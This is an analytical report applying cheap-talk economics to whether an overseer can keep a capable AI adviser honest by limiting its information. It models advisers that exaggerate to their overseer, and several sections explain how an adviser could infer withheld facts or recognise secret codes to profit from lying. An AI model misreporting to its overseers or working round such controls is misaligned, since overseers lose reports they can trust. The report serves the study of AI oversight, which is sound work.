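# Whether an overseer can bound what a highly capable AI infers from its inputs

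## Why an overseer might keep an adviser ignorant, and what that assumes

Information control is a method for getting honest advice from an expert whose interests differ from the decision-maker's. The decision-maker limits what the expert can learn so that the expert has no reason to misreport what they do learn. Economists developed the idea in the 1990s and 2000s for human experts such as stock analysts and division managers. It extends easily to AI, because a company or government that consults a capable AI system decides which files, tools and instructions the system receives, and could hold back the facts that would give it an opening to mislead. But a capable system may work out a withheld fact from the material it does receive, and then withholding the fact does not keep the system ignorant of it.

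The overseer is the person or body that asks for advice and makes the decision, and the adviser is the expert, human or machine, who gives the advice. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) describes a manufacturer choosing how much capacity to build for a new product. Headquarters is the overseer, and the regional manager, who knows the local suppliers and crews, is the adviser. She gains from running a larger division, so she wants more capacity than headquarters does. She can send any report without penalty, and headquarters cannot verify it. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk.

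### A fully informed adviser

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. In its simplest version, the right decision depends on an unknown number θ, called the state, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The adviser observes θ and sends a message, and the overseer then picks an action a. The overseer loses (a − θ)², the squared distance between action and state. The adviser loses (a − θ − b)², so the adviser's preferred action is always b above the overseer's. Both sides know b, which is called the bias. If b = 1/8 and local conditions merit a capacity of 0.40, for example, the manager wants 0.525.

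Honest reporting is not stable here, because the manager gains by exaggerating. If headquarters takes reports at face value, a manager who sees 0.40 reports 0.525. If headquarters subtracts 1/8 from every figure, she gains by reporting 0.65, and a bigger correction leads to a bigger exaggeration. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the adviser reports only which of several intervals contains the state.

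For b = 1/8 the best such equilibrium has two messages, "low" for states below 1/4 and "high" for the rest. Headquarters responds to each with the midpoint of the interval, 1/8 or 5/8. A manager who sees exactly 1/4 wants 3/8, which is equally far from both, so below that point she prefers to say "low" and above it "high". Jain and Roy show that this indifference at the boundary forces each interval to be 4b longer than the one before. With 4b = 1/2, three intervals would need a total length above 1, so there is no room for a third message. An interval of length ℓ leaves an average squared error of ℓ²/12 and occurs with probability ℓ, which makes the overseer's expected loss (1/4)³/12 + (3/4)³/12 = 7/192, or about 0.036. With no advice at all the loss is 1/12, about 0.083. (Cheap talk always has a useless equilibrium too, in which the adviser babbles and the overseer ignores it. The comparison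 here is with the best one.)

Headquarters could also stop asking and let the manager decide. She would always set capacity 1/8 too high, so headquarters would lose b² = 1/64, less than half the 7/192 it loses by asking for her advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) showed that handing over the decision beats asking for advice as long as the conflict is not too large relative to the overseer's uncertainty. Forbidding the manager from choosing a capacity above 7/8 lowers the loss a little further, to 5/384. A neutral mediator who hears the manager and then recommends an action does no better than asking her directly at this particular bias, although a well-designed one would at most other biases.

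### How ignorance restores honesty

The alternative is to change what the adviser knows and leave its role and bias alone. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions*, give a small example. A dealer offers a work of art that is equally likely to be an original, a good fake or a crude fake. The buyer gains 1 from buying an original and loses 5 from buying either fake. The dealer gains 1 from selling an original or a good fake but loses 5 from selling a crude one, because the sale will eventually ruin her reputation. A dealer who can tell all three apart would pass off good fakes as originals, and the buyer, foreseeing this, never buys. Suppose instead that the dealer knows whether the piece is a fake but cannot tell a good fake from a crude one. She would lose 2 on average by selling a fake, so she admits when a piece is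 fake. The buyer then buys the originals, and each side averages 1/3 instead of 0.

Fischer and Stocken (2001), in *Imperfect Information and Credible Communication*, had already found the effect in a model of an equity analyst advising investors. As the analyst's information improves, the quality of the information investors receive rises and then falls, so it peaks while the analyst is still partly ignorant.

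In the uniform model, suppose the adviser sees only a designed signal, the information about the state that the overseer intends it to have, and from this forms a posterior mean m, its average estimate of the state. The remaining uncertainty adds the same amount to the adviser's expected loss whatever it reports, so the adviser wants the overseer's action to be as close as possible to m + b. An honest report leads to the action m, at a distance of b. Claiming a higher posterior mean m′ leads to the action m′, at a distance of |m′ − m − b|. The lie doesn't help the adviser exactly when this distance is at least b, which means m′ − m ≥ 2b. Claiming a lower value only moves the action further from what the adviser wants. So the adviser reports honestly if any two posterior means it might hold are at least 2b apart. Equivalently, for interval signals, *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap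 Talk* (Ivanov, 2015) requires the lengths of any two neighbouring intervals to add up to at least 4b.

With b = 1/8, the required gap is 1/4. If the manager learns only which quarter of the range contains the state, her possible posterior means are 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. These are exactly 1/4 apart, so she reports the right quarter. The expected loss is (1/4)²/12 = 1/192, which is a seventh of the loss with a fully informed manager and a third of the loss from letting her decide.

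She wants as much extra capacity as before, but she no longer has the knowledge that made lying worthwhile. A manager who sees θ = 0.24 wants 0.365 and would claim that θ is in the second quarter, because the resulting capacity of 3/8 is close to what she wants. A manager who knows only that θ is below 1/4 estimates 1/8 and wants 1/4, which is as far from 3/8 as from 1/8. She is therefore indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and the calculation assumes that an indifferent adviser tells the truth. If she wanted even slightly more capacity, she would lie.

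*Informational control and organizational design* (Ivanov 2010) showed that restricting the expert's precision in this way overturns Dessein's case for delegation. The later Ivanov article uses a sequence of tests. The adviser first learns whether the state lies above a high cutoff, then above a slightly lower one, and so on, reporting after each test. An adviser who finds the state above the current cutoff gains nothing by waiting, because every action it could bring about later is lower. For b = 1/8 and very many tests, the overseer learns the state almost exactly if it lies above 1/2, and otherwise learns which quarter it lies in. This halves the loss again.

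| Arrangement, with b = 1/8 | Expected loss | In units of 1/384 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1/12 | 32 |
| Fully informed adviser, best equilibrium | 7/192 | 14 |
| Fully informed adviser decides | 1/64 | 6 |
| Fully informed adviser decides, up to a ceiling of 7/8 | 5/384 | 5 |
| Adviser sees only which quarter holds the state | 1/192 | 2 |
| Long sequence of tests (limit) | 1/384 | 1 |

### Language models in the adviser's role

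Current AI systems do not obviously behave like the adviser in this theory. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had eight language models play the fully informed adviser in the uniform model, with biases from 0 to 0.12, and logged 39,569 messages. By default, the models reported the state θ plus their bias b, rather than giving only an interval. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of reports fell within 0.002 of θ + b. On a scale from 0, where messages reveal nothing about the state, to 1, where they reveal it completely, the models averaged 0.815 at b = 0.12, excluding one that broke the message format too often. The best equilibrium reaches only 0.183. Instructing the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

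If an adviser's reports are off by a constant amount, an overseer with enough past cases to spot the offset can subtract it and recover the state almost perfectly. Limiting that adviser's information is a mistake, because it makes the reports less precise and gives the overseer no honesty it did not already have.

It is unclear how reassuring this is. The overseer in the experiment was a statistical procedure fitted to the models' own messages, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that, against such a procedure, transparent exaggeration served the models better than vague reports would have. Their results therefore don't show what the same models would do where vagueness served them better. Some of the models can partly play the equilibrium. When the prompt stated how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models gave a correct interval in 20 to 99% of messages, depending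 on the model and the bias, though perhaps by recalling a textbook formula. The other four almost never did. Reinforcement-learning agents that Condorelli and Furlan trained inside the game in 2024 did become less informative as the bias grew. Information control is a remedy for an adviser that adapts to how the overseer uses its reports, and training an AI on the results of its advice could plausibly produce such an adviser.

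### What the overseer has to know and control

The loss of 1/192 depends on the adviser holding the posterior mean that the overseer planned for, which in turn depends on the overseer knowing what the adviser knew before it saw the input. In the uniform model this is easy, because the adviser starts with the same flat expectation as the overseer. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (Lyu and Suen, 2022) lets the adviser choose which experiment it will observe, but that adviser also starts out uninformed, and it chooses in public. A language model has already learned from its training data and may have a search tool. If it has learned how similar regions fared, the message "third quarter" will not leave it with an estimate of 5/8. Ivanov noted a version of this problem in 2015. In his own 2013 design, an adviser who privately knows whether the state lies above or below some level can prevent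 honest communication. His falling-cutoff tests still work when the adviser has that particular kind of knowledge.

The overseer must also know how every input correlates with the state. Arieli and colleagues describe the designed signal as the output of a filter, a rule that assigns to each state a probability for each possible signal. Given the filter and the initial expectation, Bayes' rule determines what the adviser believes. An overseer who writes the filter chooses these probabilities, but one who hands over a folder of delivery schedules and memos doesn't know them, and the number of memos or their dates may correlate with the state.

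The scheme also assumes that the overseer controls the adviser's inputs. Ivanov applies it to defence procurement, where the military wants costlier weapons than Congress does. Congress picks the temperatures at which the military field-tests a weapon, and the military reports the results. The scheme stops working as designed once the military runs a few tests of its own. Economists have raised this objection to Ivanov's multi-stage designs outside the context of AI. The note *Dynamic cheap talk with static informational control* says the designs rest on "very demanding assumptions" about the overseer's power to alter the adviser's information between rounds. For small biases, it offers a construction that needs control only over the first signal.

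In these models the overseer chooses how precise the signal is without seeing its content, so an overseer who can decide which quarter to reveal still can't look at the quarter and skip the adviser. For example, the military runs the test, and only the manager can make sense of the supplier's accounts. Similarly, someone picks files for an AI to read because it can read them faster or better. This makes the knowledge requirements harder to meet, since an overseer who cannot interpret the files is poorly placed to say what else they reveal.

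### The argument that no overseer can enforce ignorance

"Extra inference" means whatever the adviser works out beyond the designed signal. The case against information control for a highly capable AI rests on four premises.

1. Extra inference undoes the design, because it brings back the adviser's reason to misreport.
2. The inputs and the AI's background knowledge carry information about the withheld fact.
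3. A highly capable AI extracts that information.
4. The overseer cannot measure how much the AI has extracted.

If all four hold, an overseer can withhold a fact and still have no grounds for treating the reports as honest.

Each premise is a matter of degree, and the argument needs the strong version of each. The four-quarter design has no slack, but an overseer can create some by using three equal intervals instead. The posterior means are then 1/3 apart, while honesty requires only 1/4, and the loss of 1/108 is still lower than the loss from delegation. The first premise therefore depends on how large the extra inference is compared with the slack. The second premise is about the data and the third is about the reasoner, and they can fail separately. A file may contain no trace of the fact, or it may contain a trace that no reasoner could use. Some designs hide a random choice instead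 of a fact, and for those the second premise needs a separate argument.

The fourth premise matters more than it may seem to, because extra inference is harmless if the overseer knows its size and can adjust for it. Suppose an AI can always tell which half of any interval contains the state. If the overseer tells it which quarter the state is in, it can work out which eighth, and its posterior means are then only 1/8 apart, too close together for it to report honestly. An overseer who knew this would tell the AI only which half the state is in. The AI would then work out the quarter, so its posterior means would again be 1/4 apart and the loss would still be 1/192. An overseer who didn't know would keep showing the AI quarters and believing its answers.

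## How much extra inference the design can tolerate

The first premise is that extra inference brings back the adviser's reason to misreport. Whether it does depends on how far the inference moves the adviser's estimate, and the uniform model gives an exact limit for this movement. The calculation below is original to this report and uses only the earlier condition that an adviser reports honestly when its possible posterior means are at least 2b apart.

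### The margin

Suppose the overseer divides the range into n equal intervals of length 1/n and tells the adviser which one contains the state. An adviser that knows nothing else has a posterior mean at m, the interval's midpoint, and the overseer responds to each report with the midpoint of the reported interval.

Now the adviser picks up something extra, and its posterior mean moves up to m + d. It wants the action m + d + b. An honest report leads to m, which is too low by d + b. Claiming the next interval up leads to m + 1/n, which is too high by 1/n − d − b. The adviser stays honest as long as the first miss is no larger than the second:

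d + b ≤ 1/n − d − b, which means d ≤ 1/(2n) − b.

Extra inference matters only when it raises the adviser's estimate. An adviser whose estimate falls has less reason to exaggerate, and the next interval down is always further from what it wants. Even a rise doesn't matter in the top interval, because there is no higher interval to claim.

For b = 1/8 the formula gives these margins:

| Equal intervals | Loss with honest reports | Upward move the design tolerates | Largest upward move if the adviser learns the state |
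|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/192 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/108 | 1/24 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/48 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

A larger margin reduces precision, and the loss rises quickly. With two intervals the loss is 1/48, more than the 1/64 from delegating the decision to a fully informed adviser, so three intervals is the only design in the table that has some margin and still beats delegation. No design tolerates full knowledge, because an adviser that learns the state can find it at the top of its interval, 1/(2n) above the midpoint, which exceeds the margin by b for every n.

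Extra inference within the margin doesn't hurt the overseer, because the adviser sends the same report as before. A margin of 1/24 is also larger than it looks. Suppose the adviser knows which third contains the state and has a clue about which half of that third it is in. If the clue is right with probability q, it moves the posterior mean by (2q − 1)/12, so the adviser stays honest as long as q is at most 3/4.

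With four intervals, any clue that raises the estimate makes lying worthwhile, though a small increase yields only a small gain. The adviser's gain from overstating by one interval is 2/n times the amount by which d exceeds the margin. If the adviser incurs a penalty c for lying, perhaps because its developers trained it to avoid false statements, the margin widens by cn/2. This doesn't help much unless the penalty is large. To give the four-interval design a margin of 1/24, c would have to be 1/48, which equals the adviser's average loss from reporting honestly.

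The trade-off between margin and precision holds in the uniform model but not in general. Suppose the art dealer knows that a piece is a fake but not whether it is a good one. Given her payoffs, she gains from passing it off as an original only if she is more than 5/6 sure that it is good. Her starting probability is 1/2, so she could learn a good deal from the frame or the seller's manner and still admit that the piece is a fake. The buyer already gets every original and no fakes, so this wide margin does not reduce precision. An overseer should therefore work out the margin for the particular decision before concluding that a leak matters.

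Adding noise to a file makes the AI less informed without making it more honest, so it is no substitute for coarsening the information. In *The Economics of Advice*, Ottaviani (2000) gives the adviser in the uniform model a signal that equals the state with probability t and is otherwise random, and the adviser can't tell which. The possible posterior means then form a continuous range, so honest reporting is as unstable as before. Each interval in the equilibrium is now 4b/t longer than the last, and for t below 4b the adviser conveys nothing. With b = 1/8 and t = 4/5, the overseer's loss is about 0.059, against 0.036 when the adviser sees the state perfectly.

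### Beyond the margin

Suppose the overseer uses the four-interval design with b = 1/8, and the adviser learns the exact state without the overseer knowing. The adviser now claims the next quarter up whenever the state is in the upper half of any quarter but the top one. The overseer still responds to "second quarter" with 3/8, although that message now comes from every state between 1/8 and 3/8. The expected loss rises from 1/192 to 13/768, about 0.017.

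If the overseer knows what has happened and adjusts, the loss is 7/192 (about 0.036), more than twice as much. The first correction helps, since "second quarter" should now lead to 1/4 instead of 3/8. But, as with the manager's capacity reports, each correction leads to more exaggeration. If each side keeps responding to the other's last move, the lowest message drops out of use, then the next lowest, until only the two messages of the fully informed equilibrium remain.

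The unsuspecting overseer does better because literal trust works almost like delegation. The adviser picks whichever of the four available actions is nearest to the one it wants, so the decision uses nearly everything the adviser knows and errs upward by about b. Ottaviani treats the limiting case, in which the adviser can name any action and a naive overseer carries it out. The loss is then b², here 12/768. Having only four actions adds some rounding error in the middle of the range but restrains the adviser at the two ends, for a net increase in loss of 1/768. In general, literal trust in an n-interval design loses 1/(12n²) + (1 − 1/n)b² when the adviser secretly knows the state, if the adviser would have reported honestly under that design without the leak.

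This does not mean the overseer should trust the adviser regardless of its bias. Ottaviani shows that delegation is worse than taking no advice once b exceeds 1/(2√3), about 0.29. An overseer who knew the bias was that large would not use equal intervals, since even two of them require b to be at most 1/4. The danger arises when the overseer misjudges both the bias and the adviser's knowledge. If the true bias is 3/8 and the overseer still trusts reports about quarters, the loss is 35/384, about 0.091, compared with 0.083 from ignoring the adviser.

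Literal trust also works tolerably only if the adviser expects it. In another version of Ottaviani's model, the adviser faces a sophisticated overseer with probability p and a naive one otherwise, and can't tell which. There is then an equilibrium in which it reports θ + b/(1 − p). A sophisticated overseer subtracts the exaggeration and recovers the state exactly. A naive one carries out the inflated figure. With b = 1/8 and even odds, the exaggeration is 1/4 and the naive overseer loses 1/16, four times the loss from delegation. (This version lets reports and actions run past the top of the range, and Ottaviani doubted that all of its welfare results would survive a cap.)

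An unsuspecting overseer's loss doesn't grow steadily with how much the adviser infers, and a weak clue can do more harm than full knowledge. Suppose the adviser in the four-interval design has a clue about which half of the quarter holds the state, and the clue is right only slightly more than half the time. Outside the top quarter, the adviser overstates by a whole quarter whenever the clue points to the upper half, which happens in about half of cases. The overseer's loss rises to about 11/384, or 0.029. A fully informed adviser overstates just as often, but only when the state is in the upper half of its quarter, so its overstatements do less damage.

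Equilibria can be just as fragile when the overseer is the one who knows a little more. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023) studies a model with two states and an adviser whose preferences do not depend on the state. If the overseer has even an infinitesimal amount of private information, the adviser's best equilibrium survives only if it reveals nothing or sometimes reveals one of the states for certain.

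Perhaps an adviser would not bother to infer what it is not supposed to know. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) gives this some support. It covers an adviser who studies the state at a cost, unobserved by the overseer, and proves that in every equilibrium the adviser passes on everything it learns, because it could have saved the cost of learning anything it meant to withhold. But the proof requires that learning less always costs strictly less, and a language model that has to read a whole file anyway may notice a correlation in it without extra effort. An adviser that passes on everything it learns also may not learn what the overseer would like it to. Under the four-interval design, it would accept the cost of learning whether the state is above the middle of its quarter, since it needs to know that to exaggerate profitably. Lyu and Suen's result is bleaker.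 They show that when an adviser chooses an experiment in secret and cannot commit to it, informative advice is possible only if there is also an equilibrium in which the adviser becomes perfectly informed.

### Reasoning without knowing what the adviser knows

All of these losses assume a particular leak, and an overseer will rarely know which leak has occurred. Bergemann and Morris (2013) write in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information* that what people know is "very hard to observe, as it is in the agents' minds". They ask what could happen under any information the players might have.

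They separate the basic game (the possible actions, the payoffs and the probabilities of the states) from the information structure (who observes what). Then they imagine a mediator who knows everything and privately recommends an action to each player. A pattern of states and actions is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if the states occur with their given probabilities and every player, knowing only their own signal and recommendation, is willing to follow the recommendation. This works because information affects play only through the action it leads a player to choose, so each piece of information can be treated as a recommendation to take that action.

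Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, proved that these patterns are exactly the ones that can arise when players observe a given signal and possibly more. In the art example, a fake costs the buyer five times what an original gains her, so she follows a recommendation to buy only if the piece is an original with probability at least 5/6. A rational buyer therefore ends up on average with at most one fake for every five originals, whatever she hears and whoever tells her. Deriving this limit doesn't require knowing what the dealer knows.

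The set of possible outcomes shrinks as the minimum information that players are known to have grows, because better-informed players are harder to steer. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, conclude that a designer has less influence over players who already have their own information. The AI's background knowledge therefore narrows what an overseer can achieve by choosing its files.

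The 2016 theorem covers games in which everyone moves once and simultaneously, but advice followed by a decision takes two stages. Makris and Renou (2021) extend the theorem to multi-stage games in *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games*, and show why this is needed with a two-player example. One player moves first, and the other then moves without seeing that move. If the moves are treated as simultaneous, the only predicted outcome gives each player a payoff of 1. But if the second player can see the first move, both can get 2, and a subtler signal about that move raises the first player's payoff to 5/2. The mediator therefore has to make recommendations at every stage, based on what the players have done so far. The same caution applies to an AI that learns how the overseer acted on its earlier reports.

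This theory differs from the overseer's problem in an important way, because it assumes that the players know the information structure and respond correctly to it, even though the analyst doesn't know it. An overseer who understands the situation can always ignore the adviser, so in the uniform model the overseer's loss is at most 1/12 in any equilibrium. The overseer who misjudged both the bias and the adviser's knowledge lost more than that, because trusting those reports was a mistake and not part of an equilibrium.

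*Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) studies a designer who may be wrong about what others know. Its setting is persuasion, where the designer, called the sender, chooses what information to give a receiver. The receiver then makes the decision, whereas an AI adviser only reports. In both cases the designer worries that the other party will learn more from elsewhere. Under the paper's rule, the sender first discards every policy that doesn't give the best possible guarantee in the worst case, then chooses from the rest the policy that does best if the sender's beliefs are right.

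In their example, a prosecutor wants a long sentence. The defendant is innocent with probability 1/2 and guilty of a misdemeanour or a felony with probability 1/4 each. The judge convicts if guilt is at least 2/3 likely, and imposes the maximum sentence if, given guilt, a felony is at least as likely as not. If the judge will hear nobody else, the prosecutor does best by saying "innocent" in half of the cases where the defendant is innocent and "guilty" in all others. When the prosecutor says "guilty", guilt is then exactly 2/3 likely, which is just enough to convict. This policy fails badly if a hostile witness may appear. If the witness occasionally reveals a felony and otherwise stays silent, the silence lowers the probability of guilt to just below 2/3, so the judge almost always acquits. The robust policy is to reveal every innocent defendant and leave the judge unsure only about which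 crime a guilty one committed, because evidence about the crime then can't lead to an acquittal.

The four-interval design is also at a threshold, and a similar leak makes it fail. Suppose a clue very occasionally reveals that the state is near the bottom of its quarter. The rest of the time, the absence of the clue slightly raises the adviser's estimate, and the adviser overstates in nearly every case outside the top quarter. An unsuspecting overseer's loss then approaches 5/96 (about 0.052), about three times the loss when the adviser knows everything. Coarser intervals offer almost no protection if the overseer puts no limit on what the clue might be. The worst-case loss is 11/216 (about 0.051) with three intervals and 5/96 with two.

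By contrast, letting a fully informed adviser decide up to a ceiling of 7/8 loses 5/384, or about 0.013, and leaks can't increase that loss because the adviser already has all the information. An overseer who insists on the best guarantee against every possible inference should therefore stop controlling information and delegate the decision. Dworczak and Pavan likewise find that robustness tends to favour more disclosure, but never only because the receiver might learn everything anyway.

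### The bound an overseer needs

Information control can work even if the AI infers some things it wasn't told, but it is worth attempting only if the overseer can rule out some leaks. With three intervals and b = 1/8, it is enough that nothing the AI infers raises its estimate of the state by more than 1/24. For example, it does no harm for the AI to work out which region a set of anonymous memos describes if knowing the region barely changes its estimate of the right capacity. A much smaller discovery could matter more if it bears directly on capacity.

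The design can also tolerate occasional failures of the limit. In the designs considered here, an overstatement adds at most 2b/n to the overseer's loss on average, which is 1/12 for three intervals. If the AI exceeds the margin in a share p of cases, the expected loss is at most 1/108 + p/12. This is below the loss from plain delegation if p is under 11/144, or 7.6%, and below the loss from delegation with a ceiling if p is under 4.5%. An overseer who could show that the AI exceeds the margin this rarely would have reason to keep the design.

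## Designs that hide a random choice instead of a fact

An overseer who uses the interval design has to limit what the adviser works out about the state. Other designs hide a random choice the overseer makes, such as the result of a coin toss, and some work even if the adviser knows the state perfectly. *Information Design and Strategic Communication* (Krähmer, 2021) proposes that the overseer secretly pick one of several information structures. The adviser sees a signal without knowing which structure produced it, so a false report may contradict the structure the overseer picked. The overseer can then do almost as well as by observing the state directly, even if the conflict of interest is large.

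### Catching a lie with a second data set

A simplified example with two data sets shows how this works. Headquarters has to decide whether to expand a plant, and wants to do so only if demand is high. High and low demand are equally likely. The manager wants the expansion in either case. Her payoff is 1 if the plant is expanded, 0 if it isn't, and −2 if headquarters catches her lying and takes the plant away from her.

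Coarser information does not help with this manager. Ivanov (2023) points out in *Perfect Robust Implementation by Private Information Design* that an adviser who always prefers a higher action, or always a lower one, conveys nothing useful under any publicly known signal structure.

Headquarters has two data sets, both in code, and tosses a coin to decide which one to give the manager. One is sound. The other is faulty and misrecords low demand as high with probability λ = 0.1. The manager knows how both sets work but not how the coin landed.

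| | Demand is low | Demand is high |
|---|---|---|
| Sound set | A | B |
| Faulty set | A (but C with probability 0.1) | C |

Suppose she sees A. Demand must be low, and to claim it is high she has to choose between B and C. The sound set shows A in 50% of cases and the faulty set in 45%, so the probability that she has the faulty set is 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47. Reporting B gets her the expansion if the set is sound, but if it is faulty, headquarters knows that B was impossible. Her expected payoff is 0.53 − 2 × 0.47, or about −0.42. Reporting C is worse, at about −0.58. Reporting A honestly gives her 0, so she does. When she sees B or C, an honest report already gets her what she wants.

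Headquarters makes a mistake only when the faulty set misrecords low demand, which happens in 2.5% of cases. These errors do not help deter her. A second accurate set with its own letter for high demand would deter her just as well and would let headquarters learn the state every time.

Her honesty depends on how unsure she is about the coin. Let μ be the probability she assigns to having the faulty set. Reporting B gives her (1 − μ) − 2μ on average, which is positive if μ is below 1/3. Reporting C gives her μ − 2(1 − μ), which is positive if μ is above 2/3. She is honest only while μ stays between 1/3 and 2/3, so the scheme fails if she can guess the data set moderately well.

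Suppose the formatting of the file gives the manager a clue that points to the right set 65% of the time. When the clue points to the sound set, μ falls to 0.326, just low enough for her to report B. If headquarters keeps trusting every report that fits the set it chose, it decides wrongly almost 19% of the time, up from 2.5%. If the manager recognises the set every time, she always gets her expansion, and headquarters is wrong half the time, as it would be with no advice.

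A heavier penalty widens the range of beliefs over which the adviser is honest. If a caught lie gives a payoff of −P, the adviser is honest while μ is between 1/(1 + P) and P/(1 + P), so a penalty of 9 would make the scheme safe for beliefs from 10% to 90%. But no penalty deters an adviser that is certain which set it has, and a heavy one also punishes an honest adviser that misreads an entry.

### Encrypting the state

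In this example, the letter A reveals that demand is low. The overseer can hide the state as well by encrypting it. According to Ivanov, Krähmer's construction randomises over a continuum of structures, each with its own set of possible signals. A codebook is a simple way to get the same effect.

In the uniform model, headquarters divides the range into 100 small steps, assigns each step a random twenty-digit number, and keeps the list secret. The adviser receives only the number for the step that contains the state, and has to report it. Every step was equally likely to get that number, so the adviser can't infer anything about the state from the number alone. If the adviser reports any other number, it is almost certainly not on the list. Headquarters responds to an unlisted number by setting capacity to 0, which is rational if it takes such a number as a sign that the state is 0.

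Suppose the adviser learns the state θ by other means. An honest report leads to an action at or very near θ, so the adviser loses about b². A false number leads to the action 0, for a loss of (θ + b)², which is never smaller than b². With θ = 0.40 and b = 1/8, the adviser loses about 0.016 if it is honest and 0.276 if it lies. It would like to report the number for 0.525, but from the state it can work out only which step its own number belongs to, and the other 99 entries are as random as before.

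An adviser that has the codebook can look up the number for θ + b and get exactly the action it wants. An unsuspecting headquarters then loses b², the same amount it would lose by delegating the decision.

Extra inference about the state therefore does no harm in this design, contrary to the first premise of the argument against information control. The premise still holds for inference about the code.

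### Two codes that run in opposite directions

Ivanov and Sam (2022), in *Cheap talk with private signal structures*, proved that the overseer can get perfect information from an initially uninformed adviser with a bias of any size, even if the overseer doesn't know the bias. Their design needs only two codes, and the overseer never has to catch a lie.

In the uniform model, headquarters tosses a coin and shows the adviser either θ or 1 − θ. An adviser that sees 0.70 knows only that the state is equally likely to be 0.70 or 0.30. If it adds d to its report, headquarters chooses an action that is too high by d if the adviser saw θ, and too low by d if it saw 1 − θ. For an adviser with bias b, the loss is (d − b)² in the first case and (d + b)² in the second, which averages to b² + d². A lie of size d therefore raises the adviser's expected loss by d² whatever its bias, so it reports 0.70,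 and headquarters uses the coin toss to recover the state.

For the design to work, lying has to backfire under one of the codes, and some secret codes don't ensure this. For example, if headquarters adds a secret number to every figure and subtracts it afterwards, the manager doesn't know the true figure, but she still gets 1/8 more capacity by adding 1/8 to her report.

An adviser that sees 0.50 knows the state exactly, because both codes give the same answer. It still gains nothing by lying, because it can't tell which way a lie would move the action. Ivanov notes the same thing in an example where the adviser always wants the lowest possible action. The second code in that example is curved, and a signal of about 0.63 reveals the state but gives the adviser no way to gain by lying.

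At any other signal, knowing the state is dangerous because it reveals the code. If an adviser sees 0.70 and knows from elsewhere that the state is 0.70, it can tell that headquarters is using the first code, and it reports 0.825. Vague knowledge also helps the adviser. If similar regions usually merit a high capacity, it may think a state of 0.70 is three times as likely as one of 0.30, and so assign a probability of 3/4 to the first code.

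In general, an adviser that puts probability p on the first code does best by adding b(2p − 1) to its report. Any departure from p = 1/2 therefore produces some lying, so this design lacks the margin that three intervals provide. But an overseer who suspects nothing loses at most b²(2p − 1)², which is small when p is near 1/2. For b = 1/8 and p = 3/4, that bound is 1/256, less than the 1/192 lost under a four-interval design that works perfectly. The two codes keep this advantage until the adviser is about 79% sure which one it faces. Even if the adviser is certain, the overseer loses no more than it would by delegating.

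The overseer can adjust the codes to the adviser's expectations, but only if the overseer knows them. The adviser weights how far a small lie would move the action under each code by how likely it thinks that code is. If its starting expectations aren't uniform, equal moves in opposite directions no longer cancel out, and Ivanov shows how to adjust the second code to restore the balance. His method also works when the adviser has some private information about its own preferences, but not when it has unknown private knowledge of the state.

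There is some indirect evidence that people respond to this general kind of randomisation. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) cites a laboratory experiment by Blume, Lai and Lim on randomised response, a survey method that uses chance to limit what a single answer reveals. The method made the people sending messages significantly more truthful. In its usual form, however, the questioner doesn't know the result of the random draw, whereas here only the questioner knows it.

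### Whether an expert can recognise the draw

Ambrus and Zhao (2025) object that an expert with superior knowledge of the environment will recognise which structure the overseer drew. If the expert always does, the overseer can do no better than with a publicly known structure.

The objection is strong against doctored data. A faulty sales file has to look real, but an expert on the region may know that a certain shop was closed in March or that sales never fall before a holiday. A capable language model could notice similar anomalies in a file it has never seen, and in the two-data-set example it needs to guess right only about two times in three.

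Ivanov's own illustration of the two-code method has this weakness. A company's leadership wants to know how well its human resources (HR) department works, but the department's manager collects and reports the employees' survey answers. The leadership secretly chooses whether the survey asks employees to rate the department's effectiveness or its ineffectiveness from 0 to 100. The manager sees only the numbers and can't tell whether raising them would make her look better or worse. Ivanov assumes that she has no other way to find out what the questions were, such as spying on employees, but she might be able to infer it from the numbers. If most departments score around 70 for effectiveness, an average answer of 30 suggests that the survey asked about ineffectiveness.

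A freshly generated codebook is different because nothing in the adviser's training data or in the market correlates with numbers that headquarters drew at random a minute ago. A better understanding of the region may help the adviser work out the state, but not which number belongs to any other state. If headquarters uses each codebook once and keeps it secret, the number has what cryptographers call perfect secrecy, which means that no reasoner can learn anything about the state from it.

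The second premise, that the inputs and the AI's background knowledge carry information about what the overseer withholds, is therefore false for a well-made codebook. The overseer still has to keep the codebook from the adviser, which may be difficult if the adviser is an AI agent with access to the company's file system. But this is an ordinary security problem, and restricting access to one list is easier than bounding everything an AI might deduce from a folder of memos.

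Reusing a code also reveals it. If headquarters keeps the same codebook for many plants, an adviser that sees how much capacity follows each number can work out the entries one by one. Ivanov makes a similar point about the forms students use to rate their teachers. The questions stay the same from year to year, so everyone knows whether a high score is good or bad.

### Who does the encoding

A more serious practical limit of the codebook is that someone has to look up the right number. For a new plant, headquarters could do that only if it knew which step contains the right capacity, and then it wouldn't need to ask. Ivanov observes that these designs are equivalent to one party sending a message to another with the same interests through an intermediary with different ones. The overseer's secret choice is the key that decodes the message. The adviser only delivers the message and contributes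 no judgement of its own.

Sometimes the overseer needs a courier. In the HR example, the employees know the answers and encode them themselves by responding to whichever question they receive. The leadership relies on the HR manager only because collecting the answers another way would cost more. A measuring instrument could also encode its reading if a technician set it to display either the reading or its mirror image.

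But an overseer usually wants a highly capable AI to interpret the raw material. Headquarters can't encrypt the capacity implied by a thousand supplier accounts if it doesn't understand those accounts. It could disguise the accounts instead, for example by reversing the scale of every supplier rating, but it would then have to know how this changes an honest adviser's conclusion, which is hard without understanding the accounts. A model that has learned that bad suppliers deliver late could also easily detect the reversal by comparing the ratings with the delivery dates.

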